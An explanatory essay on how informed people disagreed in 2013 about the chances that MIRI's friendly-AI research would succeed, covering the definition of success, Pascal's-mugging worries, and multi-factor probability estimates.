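# How Far Experts Disagree About Whether AI-Safety Research Organisations Will Succeed

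## The 2013 argument about MIRI's chances of success

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. In 2013 its main aim was friendly AI, an older term for such an AI that reliably acts for human good. That year MIRI's staff, supporters and critics argued about how likely it was to succeed on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Their answers differed widely, although several of them knew one another well and had read the same material. MIRI has since turned towards policy and outreach with its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, but the 2013 argument remains the best-documented case of informed people disagreeing about whether an AI-safety research programme will succeed.

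People at MIRI feared that a very capable AI without humane values would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody had ever built a friendly AI, so there was no past success rate from which to calculate MIRI's chances. Every figure for those chances was therefore somebody's credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim.

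Donors could use such figures to decide where to give. If a gift raises the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe by p, and avoiding it is worth V, the gift's expected value is p × V. V is the same for every organisation working against the same catastrophe, so a donor choosing among them has to compare p. V is also so large that a small p can justify a gift, so a person could think MIRI would almost certainly fail and still send it money.

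### MIRI in 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI. From about 2006 it did more outreach than research. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on rationality. By early 2013 it had sold the conference, spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and taken its present name.

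MIRI's remaining work was research, mostly mathematics, and MIRI (2013) gave two main reasons for this. Very few people could do good work on the strategic questions, such as how AI will develop and what anyone can do about it now. But a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

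One of the main problems concerned AI that modifies itself. Suppose an AI may replace itself with an improved version only when it can prove that the replacement will act well. Both reason in the same formal system, T. Since the replacement will act on whatever it proves in T, the AI has to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this. It states that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can prove P. If T could prove this conditional for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So the AI can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and the system would get weaker with each replacement. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and it used the name "tiling agents problem" for the problem of finding agents that can approve successors as strong as themselves.

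The other large topic was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. For example, Patrick LaVictoire and his co-authors worked on "robust cooperation", in which it is rational for programs that can read each other's code to cooperate.

MIRI was still small. The research part of its *2013 in Review* records that it ended the year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. It held one three-week workshop and four one-week workshops, which 35 researchers attended. Fifteen had a doctorate, three held a university faculty post, and almost all were under 30. Income from March 2013 to February 2014 was about $1.66 million, going by the figures in the review's fundraising part (2014). More than half came from three people: Jed McCaleb, who gave cryptocurrency, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. MIRI also asked its larger donors how they had first come across it.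 Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or its predecessor, the blog Overcoming Bias, so arguments on LessWrong were visible to people who funded MIRI's work.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, thought that 2013 had produced about as much public friendly-AI research as 2000 to 2012 combined. He called this a subjective impression, and the earlier output was small, consisting of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he wrote that MIRI had not yet found numerical measures that tracked what it cared about reasonably well. Without such measures, a donor who wanted odds of success would have to rely on someone's judgement.

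### Hurford's question

Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, was such a donor. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find where money does the most good. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), he noted that Yudkowsky and others had argued for a "medium" probability, and asked what the estimate rested on and how they defined success. He had already asked in a general thread and got no replies, but this time the question drew 146 comments.

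The people who answered differed widely in how much they knew about MIRI and its field. Yudkowsky ran MIRI's research and Muehlhauser ran the organisation. Carl Shulman, then a MIRI researcher, spent nearly all of 2013 on strategic questions. Anna Salamon, of CFAR, had sat in on earlier conversations about the odds. Wei Dai had attended MIRI's 2010 decision-theory workshop, and MIRI listed him among the outsiders behind much of the recent progress on one family of decision theories. These five could base their reasons on knowledge of both the organisation and the field. Furcas, Rain and Yosarian2 were pseudonymous forum commenters. Some of them had read a great deal of MIRI's output and raised good objections, but their figures are weaker evidence about MIRI.

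Yudkowsky first replied that hardly anyone else appeared to be doing similar work, or to care enough to start. He wrote that one more person adds little to a rope that many are already pulling, but that few were pulling on this one. He also thought the steps probably had to be done in sequence, so an early start mattered. He suspected that people who gave very low odds of progress were inferring the problem's difficulty from its importance.

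Furcas answered that progress is not the same as success. MIRI would get one attempt, in a race against researchers with the easier task of building a powerful AI of any sort, and being 80% of the way there would be worth nothing if the others finished first. Another commenter, roystgnr, argued that neglect makes MIRI's effort unlikely to be redundant, because nobody else is likely to solve the problem first if nobody else is working on it. But roystgnr added that neglect is also weak evidence that the problem is less serious than MIRI believes, and that it has no bearing on whether anyone can solve it. This seems right, and it leaves "medium" without enough support, because Furcas doubted whether anyone could solve the problem in time.

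Furcas asked again why the odds were not low, and Yudkowsky declined to give a number. He wrote that people sometimes do the impossible, and added, "I don't know how to estimate the probability of that". He said they could work out the probability after MIRI had succeeded. He accepted the label "heroic epistemology" for this attitude, and a long dispute followed over how much the record of other ambitious people and projects should lower his odds.

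Shulman said that people within MIRI differed in their estimates, and that Yudkowsky had never published a detailed explanation of his. Shulman gave all present and future work on AI risk a small-to-medium chance of making an enormous difference. MIRI's share of that chance had to be far smaller, because several factors each reduced it and their combined effect was large. MIRI was tiny compared with the whole of AI research and the world's governments. Powerful AI might be too far off for MIRI's present work to matter, or its approach might turn out to be irrelevant. Its results might even speed up dangerous AI, and other people might do the same work later anyway.

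Shulman called "medium probability" a "big overestimate" of the chance that MIRI would make the difference between catastrophe and survival. A commenter, Kawoomba, was puzzled that Shulman worked there at all. Shulman replied that MIRI's existence had been a good thing and had reduced the risk. He argued that most laboratories working on malaria vaccines will not invent one but are still worth funding. He also pointed out that the world had spent more than $100 million on asteroids, although the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was around one in 100 million.

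He did insist that MIRI could not ask people for money without some estimate. During a month in England he had met donors who were considering the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a fund that would invest their money until something better came along. Yudkowsky replied that such donors needed only relative plausibility, and could ask whether any other plan attacked the hardest part of the problem without relying on somebody else to perform a miracle. He saw none that did. He is right that donors can choose among the options by ranking them, but it is hard to see how anyone would rank a mathematics workshop against an investment fund without at least a rough estimate for each.

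Wei Dai had no objection to multiplying a small chance of success, p, by a very large value, V, but he thought this alone could not justify MIRI's work, because the work might also do harm. If the research also has a chance q of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, its expected value is closer to (p − q) × V, which could easily be negative when p is small. Dai thought a team would have to get most of the way to building a general AI before it could start on many of the problems of making one friendly. In the meantime, its results might leak or be stolen. Gathering 10 to 50 first-rate people would by itself spur competitors on, and a small team would have fewer people to catch mistakes. Yudkowsky's confidence about his chances also made Dai expect overconfidence elsewhere, and with it a high risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI, relative to the chance of success.

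Muehlhauser agreed that theft was a big worry and suggested security like the Manhattan Project's. Yudkowsky was unconvinced that the work could do net harm. He thought MIRI could mostly withhold results that would bring powerful AI closer, and he saw no plausible way for a planet to survive without something like MIRI doing this job. Dai replied that every researcher trying to build general AI is unconvinced that his own work is harmful, so others could learn little from Yudkowsky's opinion. Most of Dai's argument concerned a team that MIRI did not yet have, but part of it applied to the workshops, because he thought two of their subjects, decision theory and logical uncertainty, would help people build general AI sooner.

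Muehlhauser guessed that the best things to do for the moment were to build a movement and learn more. He thought the mathematics done at the workshops helped with both, because it attracted very able people, some of whom then turned to the strategic questions, and showed something of how hard friendly AI would be. A workshop could therefore have given him most of what he wanted without coming close to friendly AI. He added that Yudkowsky's reasons were probably somewhat different. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it".

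### The reluctance to state odds

Part of the argument was about what Yudkowsky had said in earlier conversations. Shulman wrote that Yudkowsky had answered past questions about probability by saying that he needed to believe in success to stay motivated and do productive work. Yudkowsky said he would never say such a thing, and asked whether there was any way to check. Shulman named two occasions, a discussion in New York and a meeting at MIRI's office, and said that Salamon had been at both and Muehlhauser at the second. Muehlhauser did not recall hearing anything of the kind. Yudkowsky emailed Salamon, and then asked her to post her reply.

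Salamon's account fell somewhere between the two. To her knowledge, Yudkowsky had never endorsed holding a false belief. But as best she could remember, he had said more than once that it would be hard to do top research on such problems while estimating a 1% chance of success. He had avoided giving estimates in many settings and had sometimes discouraged conversations about them. She and some others had taken this as a possible sign that he wanted to keep attention off the subject, though she said they might have misread him.

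Yudkowsky instead attributed his annoyance to the question itself, which he called "wasted motion" and a trap, since it forced a person to appear arrogant. One person who replied agreed that it was a trap, writing that claiming high odds or exceptional ability in public is not socially acceptable, even for someone who sincerely believes in them, and that this gets in the way of honest conversation. Salamon added that people easily mistake annoyance for defensiveness, especially when the annoyed person has power over them, and that she had become a bit hesitant to raise the topic.

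If others felt as she did, the views people voiced around MIRI are a skewed sample of the views they held, since doubters had reason to keep quiet and optimists to avoid sounding boastful. Shulman, who disagreed with Yudkowsky at length and under his own name, is the clearest exception. The forum commenters gave figures more freely, ranging from about 5% to 50%, though they were not all estimating the same thing.

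Hurford never got a number from Yudkowsky. On 24 December, in *Where I'm giving and why*, Wildeford (2013) wrote that he did not know which causes were best, and that he would give very little for now and save the rest for later.

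## Deciding what counts as success

Hurford had also asked how MIRI defined success, and Yudkowsky did answer that question. He wrote in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that success was most obviously building a friendly AI. He thought it would be very dangerous for MIRI to organise itself around anything less, because people who see it as their duty to lecture others rarely take on the hardest problems. But he added that he would not consider his life wasted, or feel that MIRI had let down its donors, if others reused its work after MIRI had ceased to exist, or if some future history recorded that MIRI had mattered.

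MIRI could have a tiny chance of building a friendly AI and still have a good chance of a place in the history books. So an estimate means little until the person giving it has fixed the success event, the exact occurrence whose probability they are estimating. People who argued about MIRI had at least five in mind:

- MIRI itself builds a friendly AI.
- Someone else builds one and uses MIRI's work to do it.
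- MIRI makes the counterfactual difference, meaning that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe and would not have avoided it without MIRI.
- MIRI solves the technical problems it has set itself.
- Humanity comes through, whoever is responsible.

### How the events fit together

Humanity could perish even if MIRI solved all its technical problems, for instance because the builders of the first very capable AI ignored the results, and it could survive even if MIRI solved none of them. In June 2015, the month he became MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares took questions from effective altruists in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares, 2015). He listed several ways in which MIRI's theory might turn out not to matter. MIRI might not finish it in time, people might manage to build a safe AI without understanding why it works, or someone else might develop the theory first, which he said he would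 count as a win.

MIRI could make a counterfactual difference even if nobody used its mathematics. Kawoomba, the commenter who was puzzled that Shulman worked at MIRI, argued to him that even if its research contributed nothing, MIRI would still have made more people aware of the problem. Kawoomba doubted that the Future of Humanity Institute, or the similar centre at Cambridge, would be as well placed if MIRI had never existed.

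There is a limit on how likely the counterfactual difference can be. It requires both that humanity survives with MIRI's work and that it would have perished without it, so

P(MIRI makes the difference) ≤ the smaller of P(survival with MIRI) and P(catastrophe without MIRI).

Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of survival cannot give MIRI more than a 10% chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe. The same limit applies to an optimist who thinks a catastrophe without MIRI is only 10% likely. A low estimate for MIRI could therefore come from either a pessimist or an optimist.

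People's views about the default outcome also affect whether they think MIRI might do harm. In 2015 Wei Dai asked Soares how he could tell that MIRI's research was not helping other people to build an unfriendly AI. Soares replied that humanity was heading for an unfriendly AI almost whatever happened, so the harm would mostly be that losses came sooner. He thought the research would turn few wins into losses and would create some new wins. He would rather have AI in ten years, built on a decade of good theory, than in twenty years, built from "hacks" with a year of patches at the end. His argument is reasonable for someone who shares his view of the default, but someone who expects a good outcome anyway would think that speeding up AI puts a likely win at risk.

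### The numbers from 2013

The figures that people gave in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* were for different events.

Furcas gave the highest estimate. When asked how likely MIRI was to have been valuable if a "nice intergalactic future" came about, Furcas answered definitely more than 10%, and maybe 50%. This estimate is conditional on that future, which Furcas thought very unlikely, writing that MIRI and everybody else would almost certainly fail.

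Shulman and Kawoomba also used the word "valuable" differently. Shulman took it to mean that MIRI had made the difference between catastrophe and survival. Kawoomba would have called MIRI valuable even if it had only led someone like Bill Gates or Google's Peter Norvig to put effort into friendly AI a couple of years sooner. Shulman said he had used the stricter meaning because the numbers in the discussion seemed to refer to it, and because Hurford's question about a "medium probability" required it.

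Rain gave MIRI about a 10% chance of success. Another commenter, gjm, noticed that Rain's entry on PredictionBook, a site where people record forecasts, gave 10% to a different outcome, that humanity would still be around in about a hundred years. Rain defended this by quoting MIRI's mission statement, "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". Another commenter, Pablo, pointed out that Rain had left off the start of the sentence, which says that MIRI exists to *ensure* this. If the impact were positive for reasons unconnected with MIRI, it would be odd to call that MIRI's success. Rain replied that very capable AI is bad by default and that nobody else seemed to be working on making it friendly. Shulman did not believe these claims, but for someone who believes both, humanity's success and MIRI's success are nearly the same event.

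Yosarian2 put the chance that MIRI would directly have "a big impact" at around 5%, expecting later researchers to make most of its early work obsolete. This outcome is closest to the one in which others use MIRI's work, although "big" might mean something stronger.

Shulman thought MIRI's existence had reduced the risk of existential catastrophe, but by less than 10%. He wrote that the evidence would have to improve a great deal before a 10% chance of MIRI averting a catastrophe looked reasonable.

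| Person | Figure | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furcas | More than 10%, maybe 50% | MIRI proves valuable | The future is good |
| Rain | About 10% | Humanity comes through | None |
| Yosarian2 | About 5% | MIRI directly has a big impact | None |
| Shulman | Less than 10% | MIRI averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened | None |

One person could hold all four of these figures without contradiction. Suppose she gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving, as Rain did, and thinks MIRI will have been valuable in half of the futures where humanity survives, as Furcas did. The chance that humanity survives and MIRI was valuable is then 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, which is Yosarian2's figure. The chance that humanity survives only because of MIRI can't be more than 10%, and is lower unless she thinks MIRI is the only route to survival, so she can also agree with Shulman.

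The four people disagreed mostly about things that the figures leave out. Rain's 10% and Shulman's "less than 10%" look almost the same, but the two disagreed widely about whether humanity would survive AI. Rain put the chance of survival at 10%, while Shulman wrote that AI would probably not doom humanity, which implies a chance of more than 50%.

Furcas and Shulman seem to disagree the most, but their disagreement depends partly on what "valuable" means. If humanity has more than a 50% chance of a good future, and MIRI has less than a 10% chance of making the difference, then MIRI makes the difference in less than a fifth of the good futures (0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20). That contradicts Furcas's 50% if "valuable" has Shulman's strict meaning. Under Kawoomba's looser meaning, Shulman could accept the 50%, but he would still reject Furcas's view that humanity will almost certainly fail.

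### One observer, several answers

The same thing can happen with a single person. Take an invented observer who holds three beliefs and never changes them:

- There is a 60% chance of a good outcome for humanity.
- If the outcome is good, there is a 20% chance that the builders of the first very capable AI used MIRI's work.
- If the outcome is good and they used it, there is a 5% chance that the work was indispensable, so that humanity would have perished without it.

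She gives a 60% chance that the project of making AI safe will succeed, and a 12% chance (0.60 × 0.20) that it will succeed with MIRI's help. For a donor who wants to know whether MIRI will make the difference between catastrophe and survival, her answer is 0.6% (0.60 × 0.20 × 0.05), a hundredth of her first figure. This last estimate assumes that MIRI can make the difference only through work that the builders use, which Kawoomba would dispute. If she assumed that the future is good, as Furcas did, her last two answers would be 20% and 1%.

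None of this settles how likely MIRI is to solve its technical problems. She could put the chance at 2% or 50%, since people might use partial results or ignore complete ones.

Yudkowsky and one of his critics disagreed about what counts as success in a discussion titled *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. They were discussing a talk whose speaker had multiplied several probabilities to get about 7%. One of them was a 30% chance that, if humanity makes AI safe, current work will be the reason. Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low. Even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, he wrote, the path to that success would very probably have "had something to do with MIRI", because twenty years earlier nobody could have worked on the problem at all. The critic replied that the 7% matters to a donor only if everyone lives when MIRI is funded and dies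 when it isn't.

The critic is right about what a donor needs to know, except that MIRI might also prevent some lesser loss. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think that MIRI will have had some influence, but it gives little support to the claim that MIRI will have been indispensable. The invented observer considers the first claim 20 times as likely as the second.

### What "medium" meant

When Soares took questions in 2015, Hurford's question about the "medium probability" came up again in the same words. Soares answered more than 30 questions that day, but no answer to this one appears. Somebody else asked him how likely humanity, or a good successor species, was to survive the next 1,000 years, and how likely MIRI was to be the first to create an AI better at programming than any human. He answered "Not great" to both and added that MIRI was not trying to build such an AI and was working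 on a better theoretical understanding of the problem.

Hurford's question came up again when MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, and this time Soares gave a number. He thought the phrase came from old LessWrong discussions about very small probabilities. As he understood it, Yudkowsky had been contrasting probabilities so small that people can ignore them, like the chance of winning a lottery, with ones large enough to affect their strategy, "like 1% or 10%". Soares was content to call those medium in that setting and small in others. He did not think MIRI's odds were stellar, but he was comfortable saying they were above 1%. He guessed that humanity as a whole had a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars.

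Rain had suspected something like this in 2013, writing that MIRI might mean a lower probability by "medium" than Hurford thought. Most people would take a medium chance of success to mean roughly 30% to 70%. If "medium" could mean 1%, much of the surprise at MIRI's confidence came from how people understood the word.

Soares's sense of "medium" also brings Yudkowsky and Shulman somewhat closer together. Shulman said that a medium probability, such as 10%, was a big overestimate of MIRI's chance of making the difference. Someone who put that chance at 2% could agree with him and still call it medium in Soares's sense. But Shulman may well have thought 2% too high. A commenter suggested asking outside experts whether MIRI had at least "a few percent" chance of reducing the danger. Shulman spelled out what this would mean: AI is a real danger, MIRI solves the problem, nobody else would have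 solved it, and a catastrophe would otherwise have followed. He said that no fairly chosen group of experts would put the chance of all this at a few percent.

Soares's explanation was an interpretation of Yudkowsky's words, and he said that he might be missing some context. His own figure was also for a different kind of success, which was MIRI ensuring that the first very capable AI designs would be easy to align (easy to make act as people intend). In 2013 Yudkowsky had said that success was most obviously MIRI building the AI itself. MIRI had stopped trying to do that by 2015, so the 2016 figure does not show whether anyone at MIRI had become more or less optimistic.

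### Small chances of very large gains

One reason Yudkowsky cared whether MIRI's chances were medium or tiny was that he did not want anyone to defend MIRI with the kind of argument he called Pascal's mugging. In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In Yudkowsky's finite version, a stranger demands your money and promises to use magic powers to do an enormous amount of good in return. You do not believe him, but he can always promise so much that, by expected value, you ought to pay. Yudkowsky thought that something must be wrong with such arguments.

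In *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he promised, before watching the talk, to disown its argument on MIRI's behalf if it gave friendly AI no more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving the world. He said that he did not take on long-term projects at such odds. He wrote that there ought to be at least one effort against existential catastrophe with a better chance, and that people ought to start one if there was none. He did not object to the talk's actual figure of 7%, although he did not necessarily agree with it. He considered a 7% chance of a large gain a normal reason for sane people to act, and the sort of reason they start internet companies.

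Furcas thought the odds of success were low but the benefit would be huge, and wrote that if one may not multiply the odds by the benefit, there was no reason to donate to MIRI. Yudkowsky answered that if he believed what Furcas seemed to believe, he would donate while frantically looking for some way to save his doomed world.

Shulman was willing to judge a charity by multiplying its chance of success by the value of what it might save. He noted that the world produced about $80 trillion of goods and services a year, and that its total wealth, counting people's skills, was in the quadrillions. A 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe would therefore be worth trillions of dollars. Governments had spent tens of billions on nuclear and biological risks for what he thought were much smaller chances of averting a catastrophe. So he thought a charity of moderate size could be worth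 funding even if its chance of saving the world was below 10%.

By a rough estimate, the odds could be far below 10% and still justify the spending. Suppose that a 10% chance is worth only $1 trillion and that value is proportional to probability. Then the 1-in-2,000 chance that Yudkowsky refused to act on is worth $5 billion. MIRI's income was about $1.66 million in the year to February 2014, which would be worth spending if it raised humanity's chances by one in six million.

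This calculation leaves out two important things. Shulman repeatedly pointed out that donors have other options, some of which might raise humanity's chances by more for the same money. Wei Dai also worried that the work could cause a catastrophe. A benefit of one in six million would be cancelled by a harm of the same size, and nobody can estimate either that finely. This makes very small probabilities hard to act on, even for someone who accepts the arithmetic.

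Yudkowsky and Shulman disagreed less than it might seem, because Yudkowsky's rule applied to the whole effort, not to each gift. He accepted that in any large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar adds very little to the probability of success. If a programme costs $100 million and has a 7% chance of success, a gift of $1,000 adds on average less than one in a million to that chance. Yudkowsky did not count this as Pascal's wager. He thought it would be one only if humanity's whole route to safety had a tiny probability of working and someone used the size of the prize to end the discussion.

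Soares agreed that no single team was very likely to solve the problem, and thought the right response was to fund several. If ten teams each had an independent 7% chance, at least one would succeed about 52% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because the same obstacle could stop all of them. Still, someone can consistently think that each organisation in a field will probably fail and that the field will probably succeed.

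Later writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have mostly drawn the line in a similar place. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that worries about Pascal's wager probably don't apply to people trying to reduce a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred, and that someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand is also wrong to think they have fallen for the wager. But it warns against claiming that the probability can be ignored because the future is so vast. This seems right. A chance well below 10% can justify funding MIRI, but a donor still has to argue about how large the chance is.

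The two men's principles also gave them different stakes in estimating MIRI's odds. Shulman could lower his estimate a long way and still support MIRI. Yudkowsky had said that he would not work on a project with odds of 1 in 2,000, so lowering his estimate that far would have meant giving up either his rule or his work. This is a reason to give Shulman's estimate somewhat more weight, though it does not show that Yudkowsky's is wrong.

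### Goals that someone could check

Whether anyone will ever find out if an organisation succeeded depends on its stated goal. When someone asked Soares in 2015 how MIRI measured its success, he first joked that it counted the number of friendly AIs produced. He then listed countable measures such as papers, conferences attended, workshop participants, and people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. He also included progress on the core technical problems, which he called "a very fuzzy metric". Anyone can check the counts, but MIRI could do well on all of them without making humanity any safer.

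Some of its technical goals were more definite. Soares said that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Mathematicians could judge whether someone had solved that problem. Much work would still remain, because the designers of a friendly AI would also have to make it accept correction and teach it what people value. In 2016 Soares recalled naming five big open problems the year before and saying he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. One was how to reason well about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. This goal specified a problem and a deadline, although people could still disagree about what counts as "serious" progress.

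It was harder to tell whether MIRI was making a counterfactual difference. When someone asked MIRI's staff in 2016 what would make them give up on it, Soares said he would think MIRI less important if he became convinced that universities and companies would do the same research anyway. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, gave a similar answer, and also listed steering universities and companies towards safety research as one of MIRI's main contributions. If MIRI did that very well, its own research would become redundant, which would look like a failure.

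By 2024 MIRI had changed its aims again, turning to policy and outreach because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. Its main policy aim is to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understands such systems far better. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for the general public. Everyone would know if governments signed such an agreement, so this goal is much easier to check than the goal of building a friendly AI. But MIRI could make an agreement more likely without one ever being signed, and governments could sign one for reasons unrelated to MIRI.

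The Alignment Research Center aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. This is close to MIRI's old goal, and again nobody can say whether the centre has met it until those systems exist. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, aims to develop scientific ways of measuring whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe, so that people can make good decisions about them. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. Outsiders can already check whether METR and the institute publish measurements and whether the measurements hold up. It is much harder to find out whether a measurement changed anyone's decision, and if a changed decision did prevent a catastrophe, there might be no visible evidence of it.

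## Building an estimate from its parts

Few people can directly estimate how likely MIRI is to make the difference between catastrophe and survival. It is easier to list the steps needed for that to happen, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities.

Anna Salamon did this at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in the talk whose 7% Yudkowsky and his critic later argued about. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* lists the four figures she used:

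- There is an 80% chance that someone eventually builds a very capable AI.
- There is an 80% chance that such an AI kills everyone if it has no safeguards.
- There is a 40% chance that people manage the safeguards.
- There is a 30% chance that current work is what saves them.

The product is 7.7%, which people quoted as 7%. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from the summit, mistook it for the risk from AI. That risk was much higher on Salamon's figures, which give a 38% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6) that a deadly AI arrives and nobody manages the safeguards.

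### Four factors

Her last figure covers most of what people argued about in 2013, such as whether somebody else would have done the work anyway. A more useful chain for the counterfactual difference has these steps:

- Timing: very capable AI arrives when MIRI's work can still affect it.
- Need: without MIRI, everyone else would fail to make that AI safe, and a catastrophe would follow.
- Solution: MIRI solves the problem in time.
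- Adoption: the builders of the AI use the solution, and it prevents the catastrophe.

Reading the bar as "given", the formula is

P(MIRI makes the difference) = P(timing) × P(need | timing) × P(solution | timing, need) × P(adoption | timing, need, solution).

Shulman never wrote this formula down, but most of his reasons for a low estimate fit into it. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* he told Yudkowsky that an estimate for donors would also have to account for how fast powerful AI will improve once it exists, how competent other institutions are, whether other solutions are feasible, and whether the team can carry out its research.

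On timing, Shulman asked Yudkowsky to imagine it was 1960. Would he rather have ten smart people trying to build a friendly AI until 1980, or a billion dollars and a large movement that started work in 1990? Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. Shulman meant that a problem can be very important before the time is right to work on it, and that it may be better to build up money and people first.

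Shulman also thought other people might well succeed without MIRI. He said that Bill Gates and Peter Norvig already knew about the risk but thought it was too early to act, and that they would work on it if they saw powerful AI coming. He expected early AI systems to help too. If 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, he argued, then a few hundred AIs not much smarter than people but running 1,200 times as fast should solve it in under a month. Wei Dai doubted this. He thought the hard part was philosophy, and that such AIs would probably be better at making AI more powerful than at making it friendly.

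The commenter roystgnr doubted that a solution would arrive in time, because practical people rarely wait for theory. The world's economy already depended on encryption that nobody had proved secure, and programmers had used compilers for decades before anyone produced a provably correct one.

The chance of adoption depends on the plan. If MIRI builds the AI itself, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2013, it does not have to persuade anyone else to use its results. But it has to build a powerful AI before the rest of the world does, which makes finding a solution in time much less likely.

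### Why each factor depends on the others

Estimating the four factors separately and then multiplying them is a mistake. Suppose that making AI safe is either easy or hard, with a 50% chance of each. If it is easy, others have a 90% chance of succeeding without MIRI, and MIRI has a 50% chance of solving it. If it is hard, those chances are 10% and 2%.

Others fail mostly when the problem is hard, and MIRI usually fails then too. The chance that others fail and MIRI succeeds is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 3.4%. Multiplying the overall rates, 50% for others failing and 26% for MIRI succeeding, gives 13%, which is almost four times too high because it ignores this connection.

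Shulman used this connection to argue against people who gave MIRI high odds of success. He wrote that if a small group can solve the problem in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could probably solve it much faster once it tried. So someone optimistic about MIRI's research has a reason to be optimistic about everyone else's.

Yudkowsky had an answer to this. He thought ordinary AI researchers would fail because they cared one or two orders of magnitude too little and would fall into one of many fatal traps, not because the problem was too big for them. If he is right, a careful small team could succeed where a large careless field fails, so it can be likely both that such a team is needed and that it will solve the problem. The view is coherent, but it depends on a claim about the character of AI researchers, which a donor would have to judge separately.

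The connections can also raise the estimate. If MIRI solved the problem, it would probably be better known and more respected than it was in 2013, and AI companies would be more likely to listen to it.

One way to keep track of the connections is to make a separate estimate for each of a few different worlds and weight the results. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* does this with Salamon's chain. It gives a 20% chance to a world where intelligence is "clean", a simple quantity that people can prove things about, and a 60% chance to a "messy" one, where AI develops slowly and partly by experiment. It keeps Salamon's figures for the clean world. For the messy world it uses 70%, 80%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to 3.4%. After weighting, the clean world contributes about 1.5% and the messy world about 2%.

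The post's writer added that work meant for a world with one kind of AI could do harm in a world with the other. If an institute focused on clean AI and discouraged work on the messy kind, fewer people would try to make messy AI safe. Today's AI systems, which companies train on huge amounts of data, are much closer to the messy kind. The 3.4% estimate was also for an institute that worked on messy AI, which MIRI mostly did not do in 2013.

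### Two invented observers

Suppose two people, A and B, fill in the four factors as follows.

| Factor | Observer A | Observer B | A's figure ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Need, given timing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Solution, given timing and need | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Adoption, given all of these | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| MIRI makes the difference | 5.4% | 0.018% | 300 |

A thinks MIRI has about a 1-in-19 chance of making the difference, and B thinks the chance is about 1 in 5,600. Neither holds an absurd view on any single factor, though each might think the other absurd if they compared only their overall estimates. They differ by a factor of two on timing and on adoption, which is an ordinary disagreement about the future. Their estimates are so far apart because B is more pessimistic about MIRI on every factor, and the ratios multiply. Two other people could disagree just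 as much about each factor and still reach the same overall estimate if their differences cancelled out.

The table leaves out harm, which needs a chain of its own. MIRI can cause a catastrophe only if humanity would have survived without it, so

P(MIRI causes a catastrophe) = P(timing) × P(no need | timing) × P(MIRI's work turns survival into catastrophe | timing, no need).

Suppose A and B both put the last of these at one in 1,000. For A the chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.03%, which hardly matters next to 5.4%. For B it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.027%, which is more than the 0.018% chance that MIRI saves the world. B should therefore conclude that MIRI does slightly more harm than good, even though A and B agree about how dangerous its research is.

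In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, which MIRI paid for, Steven Kaas reported that Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell believed giving MIRI more money would do net harm because its approach to friendly AI was unnecessarily dangerous.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

A and B disagree most about whether MIRI will solve the problem in time. People can't say even roughly how much work it would take. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute suggested a way to get a number anyway.

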